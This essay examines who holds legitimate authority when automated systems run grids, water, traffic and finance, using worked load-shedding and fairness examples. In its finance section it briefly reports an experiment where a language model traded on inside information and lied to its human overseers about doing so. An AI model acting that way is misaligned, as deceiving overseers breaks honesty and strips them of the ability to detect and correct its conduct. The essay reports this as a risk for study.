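# Political authority and machines that run infrastructure, finance and energy: who would rule, and by what right

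## What it means to hold authority over infrastructure

Infrastructure consists of the shared systems that a society depends on, such as power lines, water mains, railways and payment networks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows the European Union in defining critical infrastructure as the physical or virtual assets that a society needs for health, safety, security and economic well-being. An EU directive of 2022 lists eleven critical sectors, among them energy, transport, banking, drinking water and public administration. Running these systems minute by minute involves decisions that some people will dislike, such as which trains wait or which district loses power when there is too little to go round. Software already makes some of these decisions and advises on others. Does making them amount to ruling the people who depend on the service and, if so, what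 could give a machine, or the people behind it, the right to do so?

Political theorists have long asked what gives anyone the right to rule or, as Bagg and Knight (2014) put it in *Legitimacy*, why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Asking this about machines requires more precise terms, because everyday talk of "power" and "control" doesn't distinguish between several things that can exist separately.

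### Power, authority and legitimacy

A gunman who takes a wallet has de facto power, the ability to settle what happens to others, with or without a right to do so. A tax office also takes money and has force behind it, but unlike the gunman it claims political authority, a right to make binding decisions for a population, which most people think gives its members a duty to comply. The gunman's victim has a good reason to hand over the wallet but no duty to, so he does nothing wrong by running away, whereas a taxpayer who hides income does wrong if the tax office has the authority it claims.

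Political authority comes in several strengths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). A ruler with only a liberty to rule is justified in issuing and enforcing orders, but no one has a duty to obey them. A ruler might also have the power to create duties. When a government with this power sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to keep to it and not to obstruct the police who enforce it. If the ruler has a full right to rule, subjects owe these duties to the ruler.

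It is not obvious whether a grid operator needs the power to impose duties or only the liberty to enforce its decisions. A household cannot disobey a blackout the way a driver can disobey a speed limit, because the lights go out once the operator opens the circuit breaker, whatever anyone thinks about duty. The operator therefore relies mainly on the liberty to enforce, and duties matter only in marginal cases, such as residents' duty not to sabotage the substation. Much of the power in infrastructure likewise works without anyone having to obey.

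Philosophers also distinguish practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A doctor's diagnosis is the standard example of theoretical authority. If a program usually predicts overloaded power lines correctly, people may have reason to believe it, but its accuracy alone does not give anyone a duty to do what it recommends.

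Legitimacy is what makes the exercise of political power justified. Perceived legitimacy, which surveys can measure, is how far people believe a ruler or decision procedure is justified. Suppose a grid operator cuts power to a third of a city for two hours on a freezing evening to keep the whole network from collapsing. The legitimacy of that decision depends on factors such as whether the danger was real, how the operator shared out the cuts, and whether it has to answer to anyone afterwards. Residents' opinions of the decision are a separate matter, because they may be furious about a fair rota or calmly accept one that quietly spares the neighbourhoods of the well connected.

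The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean only people's belief that a regime has the right to rule. He wanted to explain why some regimes last, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that faith in an order produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does. The political theorist David Beetham objected that the test is whether people's beliefs would justify the power, not whether they happen to believe in it. In the case of the quiet exemption, residents who think everyone should share the cuts may accept the rota only because nobody told them about the favoured streets, even though it fails by their own standards.

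Most engineering evidence about automatic systems concerns ability rather than either kind of legitimacy. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) use "ability" to mean the practical power to act on a system and through it. They want governments to have both ability and legitimacy, because ability alone leads to efficient authoritarianism and institutions that have only legitimacy are impotent. A program that balances a grid better than any engineer has ability, but its legitimacy remains an open question unless ability can itself confer a right to rule.

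### What the machine does

A cognitive system, as the term is used here, is software that senses a situation, forms an estimate of it and chooses actions, with or without a person approving each one. The term does not imply consciousness. For example, a program qualifies if it reads voltages across a network, estimates the flow on lines that have no meter and picks which switch to open. A street lamp on a timer does not qualify, because it switches on at six whether or not it is dark. The range extends to the agentic systems that Engin and colleagues describe, which plan, adapt to context and pursue a goal through a sequence of actions instead of only following rules written in advance.

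Such a system needs a way to rank the actions open to it, usually an objective function. This is the quantity that its designers set it to maximize or minimize, including the weights given to competing aims. Competing aims are normal in this field. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) compares railways, air traffic and electricity, and describes decisions in such networks as trade-offs between conflicting objectives under tight time limits.

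A hypothetical example shows what the weights do. A grid is 50 megawatts short, and a program must divide the shortfall by cutting *a* megawatts from district A and *b* from district B. Neither district can give up more than 40 megawatts.

- If the designers tell the program to minimise 3*a* + 2*b*, a megawatt lost in A counts as one and a half times as bad as a megawatt lost in B. The program cuts B by the full 40 and A by 10.
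- If they use weights of 2.01 and 2, the result is exactly the same. A tiny preference for A is enough to put nearly the whole burden on B.
- If they minimise 3*a*² + 2*b*², so that deep cuts count for disproportionately more, the program takes 20 from A and 30 from B.

All three versions close the gap, and there is no physical reason to prefer one over another. Somebody decided that A's electricity mattered more, perhaps because A has a hospital, and how widely to spread the loss. These are judgements about who should bear a loss, like those parliaments argue over in budgets, though here they are expressed as two numbers and an exponent.

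How much such a system decides also depends on what a person still has to do before its choice takes effect. Four degrees of automation are enough for most purposes: advice, approval, veto and independent action. The advisory example below is GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The other examples come from Sharma and Pursiainen.

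| Degree | What the person does | What follows if the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Chooses and acts | No action | GridOptions gives evidence for and against several remedies |
| The machine acts after approval | Approves or refuses each action | No action | Restoring service after a failure |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | Watches, and can step in | The machine's choice takes effect | Steady running of a stable system |
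| The machine acts alone | Sets limits beforehand | The machine's choice takes effect | Balancing load within milliseconds |

Sharma and Pursiainen consider the distinction between approval and veto crucial, and the third column shows why. If a person must approve each decision, an arrangement known as a human in the loop, the machine stops when the operator is distracted, but if the person has only a veto, the machine goes ahead. An override is the power to stop or replace a machine's decision, and it may exist in law without being usable in practice.

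Their own list of modes leaves out the advisory machine and includes "human-in-command", in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for calling in a human. This mode seems to describe who writes the objective function rather than how much is automated, and it can be combined with any row of the table. The rows do differ in when competing aims are weighed. GridOptions can present several remedies and leave the operator to trade one aim against another at the time. A machine that acts alone within milliseconds must have its weights set in advance, so whoever sets them has decided part of the response to every future emergency without knowing what it will be.

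Railways have their own scale, which *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out as five Grades of Automation. At grade 0 the driver does everything. At grade 1 a person still drives, but an automatic protection system supervises and can overrule them. At grade 2 the roles reverse, with the system controlling traction and braking while the driver supervises. At grade 3 there is no driver but staff remain on board, and at grade 4 even emergency functions are automatic. Moving along the scale also changes the jobs that remain, since supervising a train is different work from driving one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) make the general point in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it.

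### Why infrastructure is political

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986) is the classic reply to the view that pipes and cables are neutral and that politics comes only from the people who use them. By politics, Winner meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and he described two ways in which technical things can embody them.

Sometimes a design settles an issue for a community that could easily have been settled differently. American buses, buildings and pavements long kept many disabled people out of public life. Winner attributed this more to neglect than to intention, and after a movement in the 1970s drew attention to it, designers rebuilt a wide range of things. His example of the mechanical tomato harvester is less comfortable, because nobody was careless. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but at more than $50,000 it suited only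 large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner compared such innovations to legislation, in that the choice is widest at the start, and then money, equipment and habit fix it in place for generations.

In other cases the technology itself seems to require a particular political arrangement. Winner's clearest example was the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any regime. He distinguished this strong claim from a weaker one, that a technology suits some arrangements better than others. Advocates of solar power, for example, said it suited local democracy. Winner thought the evidence showed that central, hierarchical management suits railways and electricity, but he left open whether they require it, because the answer depends partly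 on which other moral claims people choose to weigh against smooth running. He worried that in societies full of large technical systems nobody does this weighing, and that appeals to liberty or equality are dismissed as "no way to run a railroad".

AI is mostly more like a road network than a bomb, because its political effects depend on how people design and use it. A road network can carry everyone to work or strand people who live in the wrong place, depending on where planners put the roads. Likewise, software that forecasts water demand can help residents challenge the utility's plans or help the utility ration their water without explanation. The technology doesn't ensure a democratic outcome, and autocratic governments can use the same tools to make their bureaucracies more effective. In some cases, the technology does limit how people can exercise authority. If a grid needs correcting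 within milliseconds, no person can approve each correction, and insisting on approval would mean giving up that kind of grid. This requires automating the corrections, but it doesn't determine what weights the system uses, who sets them, or who can have them changed.

Winner's picture fits AI badly in one respect. A harvester stays as its makers built it. Writing about social media, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that algorithms have less determinate politics, because their operators and data constantly recalibrate them. A grid controller that keeps learning would be similar. The moment of widest choice, which for Winner comes once, would recur, and most of the people affected would not know it had.

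### Plato's guardians and the administration of things

The idea that those with the right knowledge should rule goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, which entrusts the city to guardians, a small class prepared by long education. Plato compared ruling to technical skill. Sailors at sea must obey a captain, patients sensibly defer to a physician, and a state, he suggested, is rather like a ship. Modern arguments for guardianship, or for epistocracy (rule by those who know most), have the same basic structure. With automated infrastructure, the technical task and governing are no longer merely alike, because a machine that decides who has electricity tonight is both running the grid and governing the people who depend on it.

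Some later thinkers hoped that technical management would make ruling unnecessary. Engels predicted in *Anti-Dühring* that after the abolition of classes the state would die out, and "the administration of things" would replace the government of persons. He credited the idea to the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon. *The Administration of Things*, a history of the phrase, traces it instead to Saint-Simon's assistant Auguste Comte, who meant that experts would discover the laws of social life, and these would replace the arbitrary will of rulers. Engels had in mind workers running their own production, with no special role for experts. He still expected discipline, and wrote in 1872 that the machinery of a big factory was "much more despotic" than any small capitalist. The two positions are consistent only if "the state" means the repression of one class by another, which is roughly how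 he used the term. Twentieth-century critics thought he had hidden the problem of ruling. Raymond Aron replied that whoever wants to administer all objects must control all individuals too. Isaiah Berlin argued in a 1958 lecture that the idea assumes people already agree about ends, because only then are questions fit for "experts or machines".

Berlin's condition fails in the two-district example, because everyone may agree that the grid must balance and still disagree about A and B. The old hope therefore does not solve the problem, which divides into three questions. The first is whether machines will decide such things or continue to advise the people who do. The answer depends on engineering and institutions, and may differ between a power grid and a central bank. The second is whether machines that decide would be ruling. A lift controller decides who waits, and nobody thinks it governs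 the building, but some writers already speak of algocracy, government in which algorithms structure and limit how far people can take part in public decisions or understand them. The third is what could make such rule rightful, if it is rule: good results, reasons that people can follow, their consent, or a grant of power that they can take back.

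## Electricity, water and transport: what automatic systems decide

On a power grid, whether a machine decides or only advises depends mostly on how much time there is to act. Electricity is still hard to store cheaply in large quantities, so generators have to produce it at the moment people use it. It also flows along every path open to it, and operators can't route it the way a telephone exchange routes a call. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction from the US federal energy regulator, gives these as the two basic reasons grids are so demanding to run, because together they let a small fault spread very quickly. Engineers gave the fastest decisions to automatic devices decades ago and left the slower ones to people. AI is now being introduced mostly for those slower decisions.

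### From the meter to the switch

Control starts with instruments at power stations and substations, which send readings of voltage, current and output to a control centre. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Companies that represent generators there report the limits of each unit every few seconds, according to ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025).

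Some readings arrive late, contradict each other or never arrive, so a program then estimates the state of the whole network by looking for the set of voltages and flows that best fits all the readings while obeying the laws of physics. Suppose 300 megawatts (MW) flow into a substation and 180 leave on one of its two outgoing lines. The other line must be carrying about 120, even if its meter shows 40. PS-Wiki's *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch* describes how PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, keeps a computer model of its network and continuously recalculates the network's real-time state. Operators use the estimate to check that the grid would survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or line. If they lose one, they generally have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within normal limits.

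Control room operators see the grid only through their computer systems. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off. The alarm system that should have alerted the operators had failed, and according to FERC, they tried for an hour and a half to understand what was happening while one line after another overloaded. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Operators can cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but only if they recognize the need in time.

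A dispatch program uses the estimate to calculate how much each generator should produce. ERCOT's program issues new instructions and prices every five minutes. Demand changes between runs, and any mismatch with generation shifts the frequency of the current, which American grids hold at 60 cycles a second. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency falls, and a governor on each generator responds within a fraction of a second by letting in more steam. According to lecture slides from Caltech (2025), this local response settles in about 30 seconds, and a central controller then takes a few minutes to restore the normal frequency. If a large generator fails in Kentucky, generators from Miami to Toronto raise their output slightly before any operator can act.

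Automatic switching determines who has electricity. A relay that senses a fault opens a circuit breaker, waits, and closes it again in case the fault has cleared. If the grid's frequency falls far enough, other relays disconnect whole groups of customers to stop the grid from collapsing. Engineers chose those customers in advance, when they decided which circuits the relays would disconnect.

Operators can also disconnect customers by hand. On 2 July 1996 a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly tripped a parallel line, and the disturbance spread. When similar conditions returned the next day and the voltage around Boise began to collapse, an operator disconnected customers there to keep the wider system running. A relay can make the same decision, but only the operator could have been asked that afternoon to explain why Boise was cut off.

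### Who loses power in a shortage

The dispatch program solves a problem of this form:

minimise Σ *cᵢ*(*gᵢ*) + Σ *vⱼuⱼ*

Here *gᵢ* is the output of generator *i*, and *cᵢ*(*gᵢ*) is what that output costs. For each group of users *j*, *uⱼ* is the demand that goes unserved, and *vⱼ* is the cost that someone has assigned to each megawatt-hour (MWh) of it. The program can choose any values that meet three conditions:

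- Generation equals the demand that the grid actually serves: Σ *gᵢ* = Σ (*dⱼ* − *uⱼ*), where *dⱼ* is what group *j* wants.
- The flow on every line stays within what the line can carry: |*fₗ*| ≤ *Fₗ*.
- No generator exceeds its capacity, and no group loses more than it wanted.

On most days there is enough power, so every *uⱼ* is zero and the second sum makes no difference. An operator could run the program for years without anyone noticing the values of *v*.

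The following example of a shortage uses invented figures. Users A, B and C want 300, 400 and 300 MW, a total of 1,000 MW, but only 900 MW is available for the next hour. The assigned outage costs are $20,000 per MWh for A, $10,000 for B and $4,000 for C. Every generator is already running at full output, so the first sum is fixed and the program can minimise only the cost of unserved demand. The table compares its allocation with those produced by two other rules.

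| Rule | A loses | B loses | C loses | Assigned cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 0 MW | 0 MW | 100 MW | $400,000 |
| Lowest cost, but nobody loses more than 15% | 0 MW | 55 MW | 45 MW | $730,000 |
| The same percentage for everyone | 30 MW | 40 MW | 30 MW | $1,120,000 |

Minimising cost takes the whole shortfall from C, which loses a third of its power. If the same shortage comes back the next day, C loses a third again, because the formula doesn't account for earlier cuts.

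The first plan is optimal, but only for those three prices. If C's figure rose from $4,000 to $10,001, the whole cut would move to B. Physics doesn't determine which figure is right, just as it didn't determine the weights for the two districts earlier. If a city council passed a rule that C is always cut first, its members would have to defend the rule to people who live in C. A planner who enters $4,000 in a settings file makes an equally political choice with the same result, but the residents may never hear of it.

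Giving everyone the same weight doesn't avoid the choice. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (*Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, 2024) use a formula much like the one above, but with a single weight for all unserved demand, large enough that the program puts avoiding cuts ahead of saving on generation. In the example, a single weight would make every way of dividing the 100 MW equally good, so the result would depend on the limits of particular lines or the order in which the software searched. Zhou and colleagues warn that the cheapest cuts can favour some places over others, especially when the aim is to relieve local congestion.

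They propose adding conditions. One limits how far any area's percentage cut can exceed the average, another limits the gap between any two areas' cuts, and a third limits how heavily cuts can fall on places with a given feature, such as residents' age or income. If the permitted gap is zero, every area takes the same percentage cut, as in the last row of the table. Someone must choose the number in each condition, so setting a parameter is still a political choice, but "no area may lose 10 points more than another" is easier to debate than a price per megawatt-hour.

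Operators have had a good reason to leave out fairness conditions, because emergency power cuts have to happen within milliseconds to seconds and the full problem takes too long to solve. Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which limits will restrict the answer, which reduces the problem to a set of linear equations that a computer can solve in milliseconds. They tested it only in simulation, on a toy grid with three nodes and a more realistic one with 73. If it works on real grids, lack of time will no longer justify ignoring fairness in an emergency.

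### What fairness costs, and who sets the price

*Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how engineers build fairness into local grids and finds that optimisation is utilitarian by default, maximising the total benefit regardless of who receives it. For example, solar panels at the far end of a line cause voltage problems sooner than panels near the substation, so an efficient controller reduces their output more often, and their owners lose income because of where they live.

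The review sorts the alternatives into five notions of fairness. Shares can be equal, proportional to demand or equipment, or based on what each member contributes. A bargaining rule trades efficiency against equality at an agreed rate, and a threshold rule switches from one aim to the other once someone is badly enough off. Engineers measure the lost efficiency by the "price of fairness", (*U* − *F*)/*U*, where *U* is the total benefit under the efficient plan and *F* is the total under the fair one.

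This ratio looks more objective than it is, because it depends on whether the analyst counts the losses from the cuts or the value of the electricity that people still receive. In the invented shortage, cutting everyone's supply by the same percentage costs $1,120,000 an hour instead of $400,000, an increase of 180%. But if the analyst counts the value of the electricity delivered, the efficient plan provides $10.8 million an hour and the equal one $10.08 million, so the price of fairness is under 7%. De Carvalho and colleagues say that regulators decide how high a price is acceptable, while network companies usually pay it and well-placed customers pay some of it too. Showing a regulator only one of the two percentages influences what price the regulator will accept.

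Fairness can also require little sacrifice in practice. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) models repairs after a disaster, when crews must reconnect isolated areas and operators must share limited power among connected ones. Improving service for the worst-served places can mean changing the order of repairs. Directing scarce power to more vulnerable communities sometimes requires little extra sacrifice, because operators have more freedom to move power around within a connected area. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) adds fairness as a single extra condition in a model of a damaged grid, so planners can tighten it gradually and see the trade-off at each step.

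The assigned costs have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a survey. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), by a consulting firm, asked Texan customers about hypothetical power cuts. For a one-hour outage on a weekday afternoon without warning, it estimated these values per MWh:

| Customers | Value of lost load | What the survey measured |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $3,964 | Willingness to pay to avoid the outage |
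| Small businesses | $666,907 | Estimated losses |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | Estimated losses |
| All of ERCOT's region | $35,685 | Average weighted by electricity use |

ERCOT recommended the overall figure, rounded to about $35,000, for planning, such as judging whether new power stations are worth building. It did not propose using the separate values to decide whom to cut off. Putting them into the dispatch formula would make a megawatt-hour in a small shop count about 168 times as much as one in a home. Part of that gap is real, since a small firm uses little electricity and can lose a day's trade. Another part arises because the survey asked households what they would pay, which depends on how much money they have. A low-income family that depends on an electric heater may offer less to keep it running than a rich family would for a wine fridge. In addition, only 3%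 of the households invited in the competitive areas completed the survey.

Operators seldom solve such a refined problem in real shortages. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) reports that they have traditionally decided where to cut power on technical grounds, such as stability, voltage and the importance of the load, so some regions suffer unfair interruptions. *Fairly Wired* (2025), which looks at countries where demand regularly exceeds supply, finds that cuts usually serve only to balance the two. Optimisation could therefore make shortages fairer, but it would require somebody to write down weights that operators have so far left to habit.

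### What AI does in control rooms in 2026

None of the steps from reading a meter to operating a switch requires AI in the modern sense. Relays follow fixed settings, and a dispatch program solves a formula that an engineer can read term by term. Machine learning is used mostly to provide advice on decisions that allow more time.

| Decision | Time available | What makes it or helps with it | Degree of automation |
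|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a faulty line | Well under a second | Relay with fixed settings | The machine acts alone |
| Correct the frequency | A fraction of a second to minutes | Governors and central controllers | The machine acts alone |
| Set generators' output | Five minutes | Optimisation program | The machine acts unless vetoed |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Minutes to hours | An operator, sometimes with AI such as GridOptions | The machine advises |
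| Prepare for expected demand | Hours to a week | Machine-learning forecasts | The machine advises |
| Connect new power stations and users | Months or years | Engineers, increasingly with AI | The machine advises |

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a report by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, by August 2025 ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast how much charge the state's batteries would hold and how much power large flexible users would take, from two hours to a week ahead. It was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. It listed faster real-time optimisation and language models that recommend emergency cuts only as possible future uses. ERCOT said adoption was slow partly because it is difficult to explain what the models do.

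Utilities and grid operators have adopted AI faster in planning and maintenance, because a mistake there rarely causes an outage the same day. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy have used AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power stations. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, describes ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working on machine learning for the same purpose. Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*.

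California's grid operator began a pilot of generative AI in 2025, starting with outage management. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) presented it as the first time a US grid operator had brought AI into its processes in this way. The work is mostly reading, and DISTRIBUTECH's conference listing *Here, at last* mentions the countless hours that operators spend on information about outages. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows an AI dashboard for control-room alarms, developed at a US national laboratory. Britain's system operator, NESO, has a more ambitious goal. Its *The Volta programme* describes innovation projects with Tapestry, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, to bring AI into its control room. Slides by the programme's manager, Ahmadi, in *Volta programme*, call the goal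 "AI-powered dispatch of renewables".

Much of the new American work comes under the Genesis Mission, which the US Energy Department launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science and energy. For the grid, the Department of Energy wants decisions in planning, connection, operations and security to be up to 20 to 100 times faster. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) announced nearly 300 projects across all fields. The mission's work on the grid, from this and other announcements, includes these projects:

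- A team led by Arizona State University is building an AI that assesses stresses on the grid, such as extreme weather, and offers solutions to operators, as KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026) reports.
- Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million project from the mission's second phase, which will simulate what happens when new users join the grid. The American Public Power Association dates the funding announcement to 1 September and gives the target as a billion scenarios in 24 hours.
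- A team at the National Laboratory of the Rockies is working towards a grid that can react quickly to disruptions and make complex decisions, according to NLR's *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research*.

The first two of these would leave the decision with people. An engineer still makes the decision when a connection study takes a day instead of three months. Live operation is different. If it became 100 times faster, an operator who would have had ten minutes to question a remedy would have six seconds, which is only enough time to accept or reject it. The operator's role would change from approving remedies to vetoing them, even though no one had decided to give the machine more authority.

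Advice can matter a good deal even before that happens. Suppose that in the invented shortage the forecast the day before had been 900 MW instead of 1,000. The operator would have seen no reason to start a spare power station that needs several hours to warm up, so the forecast would have partly caused the shortage. The dispatch program would then divide the shortage and cut C's supply, though no one had approved cutting C on either occasion.

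It may also be hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. An expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is only one person's judgement, but a commentary published by Utility Dive makes a similar point about security software. In its example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts, and the utility has no record of why the other 9,500 were dismissed. Regulators in New York also warned in September 2026 that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

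Older software is not always transparent in practice either. ERCOT found that most wrong prices in its market came from bad data fed into the dispatch program, and that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. But once somebody noticed an error, they could trace the price by comparing the inputs with the formula. A utility that uses a learned model may be unable to trace a decision this way if it has not saved the inputs and the version of the model.

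### Water: pumps, pressure and drought

Water moves more slowly than electricity and is much easier to store, so its controllers can take minutes or hours to respond. A pumping program typically chooses when to fill the tanks to hold down the electricity bill, while keeping tank levels and pressure above set minimums. It optimizes for the utility's costs and accounts for customers only through those minimums. If someone sets a minimum too low, households at the top of a hill or the end of a long pipe are the first to notice.

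Leakage from water pipes rises roughly in proportion to pressure, so lowering the pressure at night, when few people are using water, saves a lot of it. In 2001, engineers installed automatic pressure control in Khayelitsha, a large township in Cape Town. McKenzie and colleagues (2004) reported in *Leakage reduction through pressure management in Khayelitsha* that the average flow into the area fell by about 40%. Residents bear the risk of reduced pressure, but they lost little water that they were using, because most of the saving came from leaks in household plumbing.

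Automatic systems also control drainage. South Bend, Indiana, fitted its sewers with sensors and valves that redirect storm water to pipes with room to spare, and the city's contractor has reported a fall of more than 70% in the volume of overflow into the river. Because space in the pipes is limited, the system balances the harm of overflow to the river and everyone downstream against the risk of backing water up into someone's street.

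A drought makes the allocation of water explicit. During Cape Town's shortage of 2017 and 2018, the city fitted meters at heavy users' homes that shut off the supply once a household had used its daily allowance, typically 350 litres, and restored it the next day. The meters work automatically, but their rule is simple enough for anyone to criticise. Because the flat allowance doesn't depend on household size, a family of four gets about 87 litres per person and a household of ten gets 35, unless it successfully applies for more.

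On the Colorado River, which supplies seven US states and Mexico, a forecast triggers cuts in water deliveries. Under guidelines adopted in 2007 for the years through 2026, the federal government projects each August how high Lake Mead will be at the start of January, and a level at or below 1,075 feet sets off the first tier of shortage. That happened for the first time for 2022, when Arizona gave up about 18% of its yearly share, Nevada about 7% and California nothing. A computer model's projection triggered the shortage, but the states had publicly negotiated each state's cut years earlier, so anyone in Arizona who thinks the split is unfair knows which document to challenge.

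### Transport: whose time counts

Adaptive traffic signals control a junction roughly as dispatch controls a grid. Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, detects approaching groups of vehicles and calculates the order of passage that gives the least total delay. *Smart Urban Signal Networks* (Smith et al., 2013) reports a test at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, where travel times fell by about 25% and waiting time by about 40%. Surtrac controlled the signals itself, second by second, whereas Google's Green Light project suggests signal timings to city engineers, who decide whether to use them.

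The total delay at a junction depends on what the designers count. Suppose a bus carrying 40 people and ten cars carrying one person each arrive from different roads, and either the bus or the cars must wait 30 seconds. If the program counts vehicles, stopping the bus adds 30 vehicle-seconds of delay and stopping the cars adds 300, so the bus waits. If it counts people, stopping the bus adds 1,200 person-seconds and stopping the cars adds 300, so the bus goes first. Pedestrians may not count at all if the sensors detect only vehicles. The program can then minimise the delay it measures while people on foot wait a long time, and evaluators who measure only vehicle travel times will judge it a success.

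Driverless fleets have stronger measured results than almost any other automatic system in this field. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury. Pedestrians, who never agreed to share the road with these cars, seem to have gained at least as much as the passengers.

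In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in uncertain cases a car may ask remote staff for confirmation, and the outage caused so many requests at once that answers came late. Cars waited at junctions and blocked the people behind them. The human check that makes a single car more cautious had slowed the whole fleet and delayed drivers who weren't Waymo's customers.

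In air traffic, the rule for sharing out delay is older and better known to those it affects. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that an American airport can receive, software assigns the remaining landing slots in the order of the original schedule, and airlines may then swap flights among their own slots. Each flight counts equally, so a regional jet with 50 passengers has the same claim to its slot as an airliner with 300. Airlines accepted this rule because it doesn't penalise them for reporting that a flight is late or cancelled. Passengers had no say in it, and a rule that minimised their total waiting time would move more of the small planes to the back of the queue.

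Collision avoidance goes furthest in giving a machine authority over people. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when two are less than a minute from colliding, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the system told a Russian crew to climb while a human controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own system instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the system even if a controller contradicts it. On most aircraft the pilot still moves the controls, so by the usual scale the system only advises. But unlike a household in a blackout, the pilot has a duty to obey, because governments wrote that duty into the rules for this one narrow task.

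## Finance: trading, payments and central banking

Traders can't check their estimates against the laws of physics as a grid operator can, because the price of a share depends on what other people, and increasingly their programs, will pay for it. Finance also has no equivalent of the dispatch program that divides a shortage among users. Thousands of firms run their own software, each with its own objective function, and a crash can wipe out savings without anyone having decided that it should. Central banks do make decisions for everyone. A machine might one day make those decisions, but a more immediate worry is whether central bankers can manage markets full of trading programs.

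### How trading and payment agents act

A trading program reads prices and news, estimates where prices are heading and how much its owner could lose, and sends orders to an exchange. Firms have used such programs for decades. Most high-frequency traders, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, have a narrow aim in one security or a closely related pair. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), AI agents can pursue broader goals across many markets and change strategy as they learn.

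The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier distinguishes two kinds of AI agent. Some are language models with instructions and tools, while others learn by trial and error to maximise a stated quantity such as profit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) explains that the second kind can learn the wrong goal. Suppose a firm trains a program on decades of data in which interest rates mostly fell. Long-term bonds did well throughout, so the program may simply learn to hold them. When rates rise, it keeps holding them and loses money.

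Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and to maximise profit, then gave it inside information. The model traded on the information and lied to its human overseers about doing so.

In June 2026 trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). Similarly, shopping agents recommended products, but people still made the payments. Technology and payment companies were working to automate payment too, so that a customer could tell an agent to "refill my fridge" and thereby consent in advance to purchases she had not seen. Breeden said that regulators and industry still had to work out how people should authorise many transactions at once, and who should bear the loss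 when one is mistaken or fraudulent. If an agent mistakenly orders forty litres of milk, the customer, the shop, the bank and the agent's developer could all blame each other.

Automatic payments also depend on the power grid. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked. Brunnermeier points out that the machines, depots and transport that supply cash decay as fewer people use cash, so several central banks keep an emergency supply. Breeden asked whether banks should also be able to take over each other's basic functions in a crisis, as Ukrainian banks have under a programme that began in 2022.

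### Why similar agents deepen a fall

Suppose ten funds each hold a large block of the same share, priced at 100. Each fund's program sells its block when the price falls to a set level, and every block sold lowers the price by 1. Bad news then lowers the price to 97.

- If the trigger levels are spread out at 98, 96, 94 and so on down to 80, the first program sells and the price drops to 96. That triggers the second, which takes it to 95. The fall stops there, because the third program is waiting for 94.
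- If all ten programs have a trigger level of 98, they all sell and the price ends at 87.

The news was the same in both cases, and every program did what its owner wanted. In a real market, some traders would also see 95 as a bargain and buy. These differences of opinion absorb shocks, and a market loses that protection when its members think alike.

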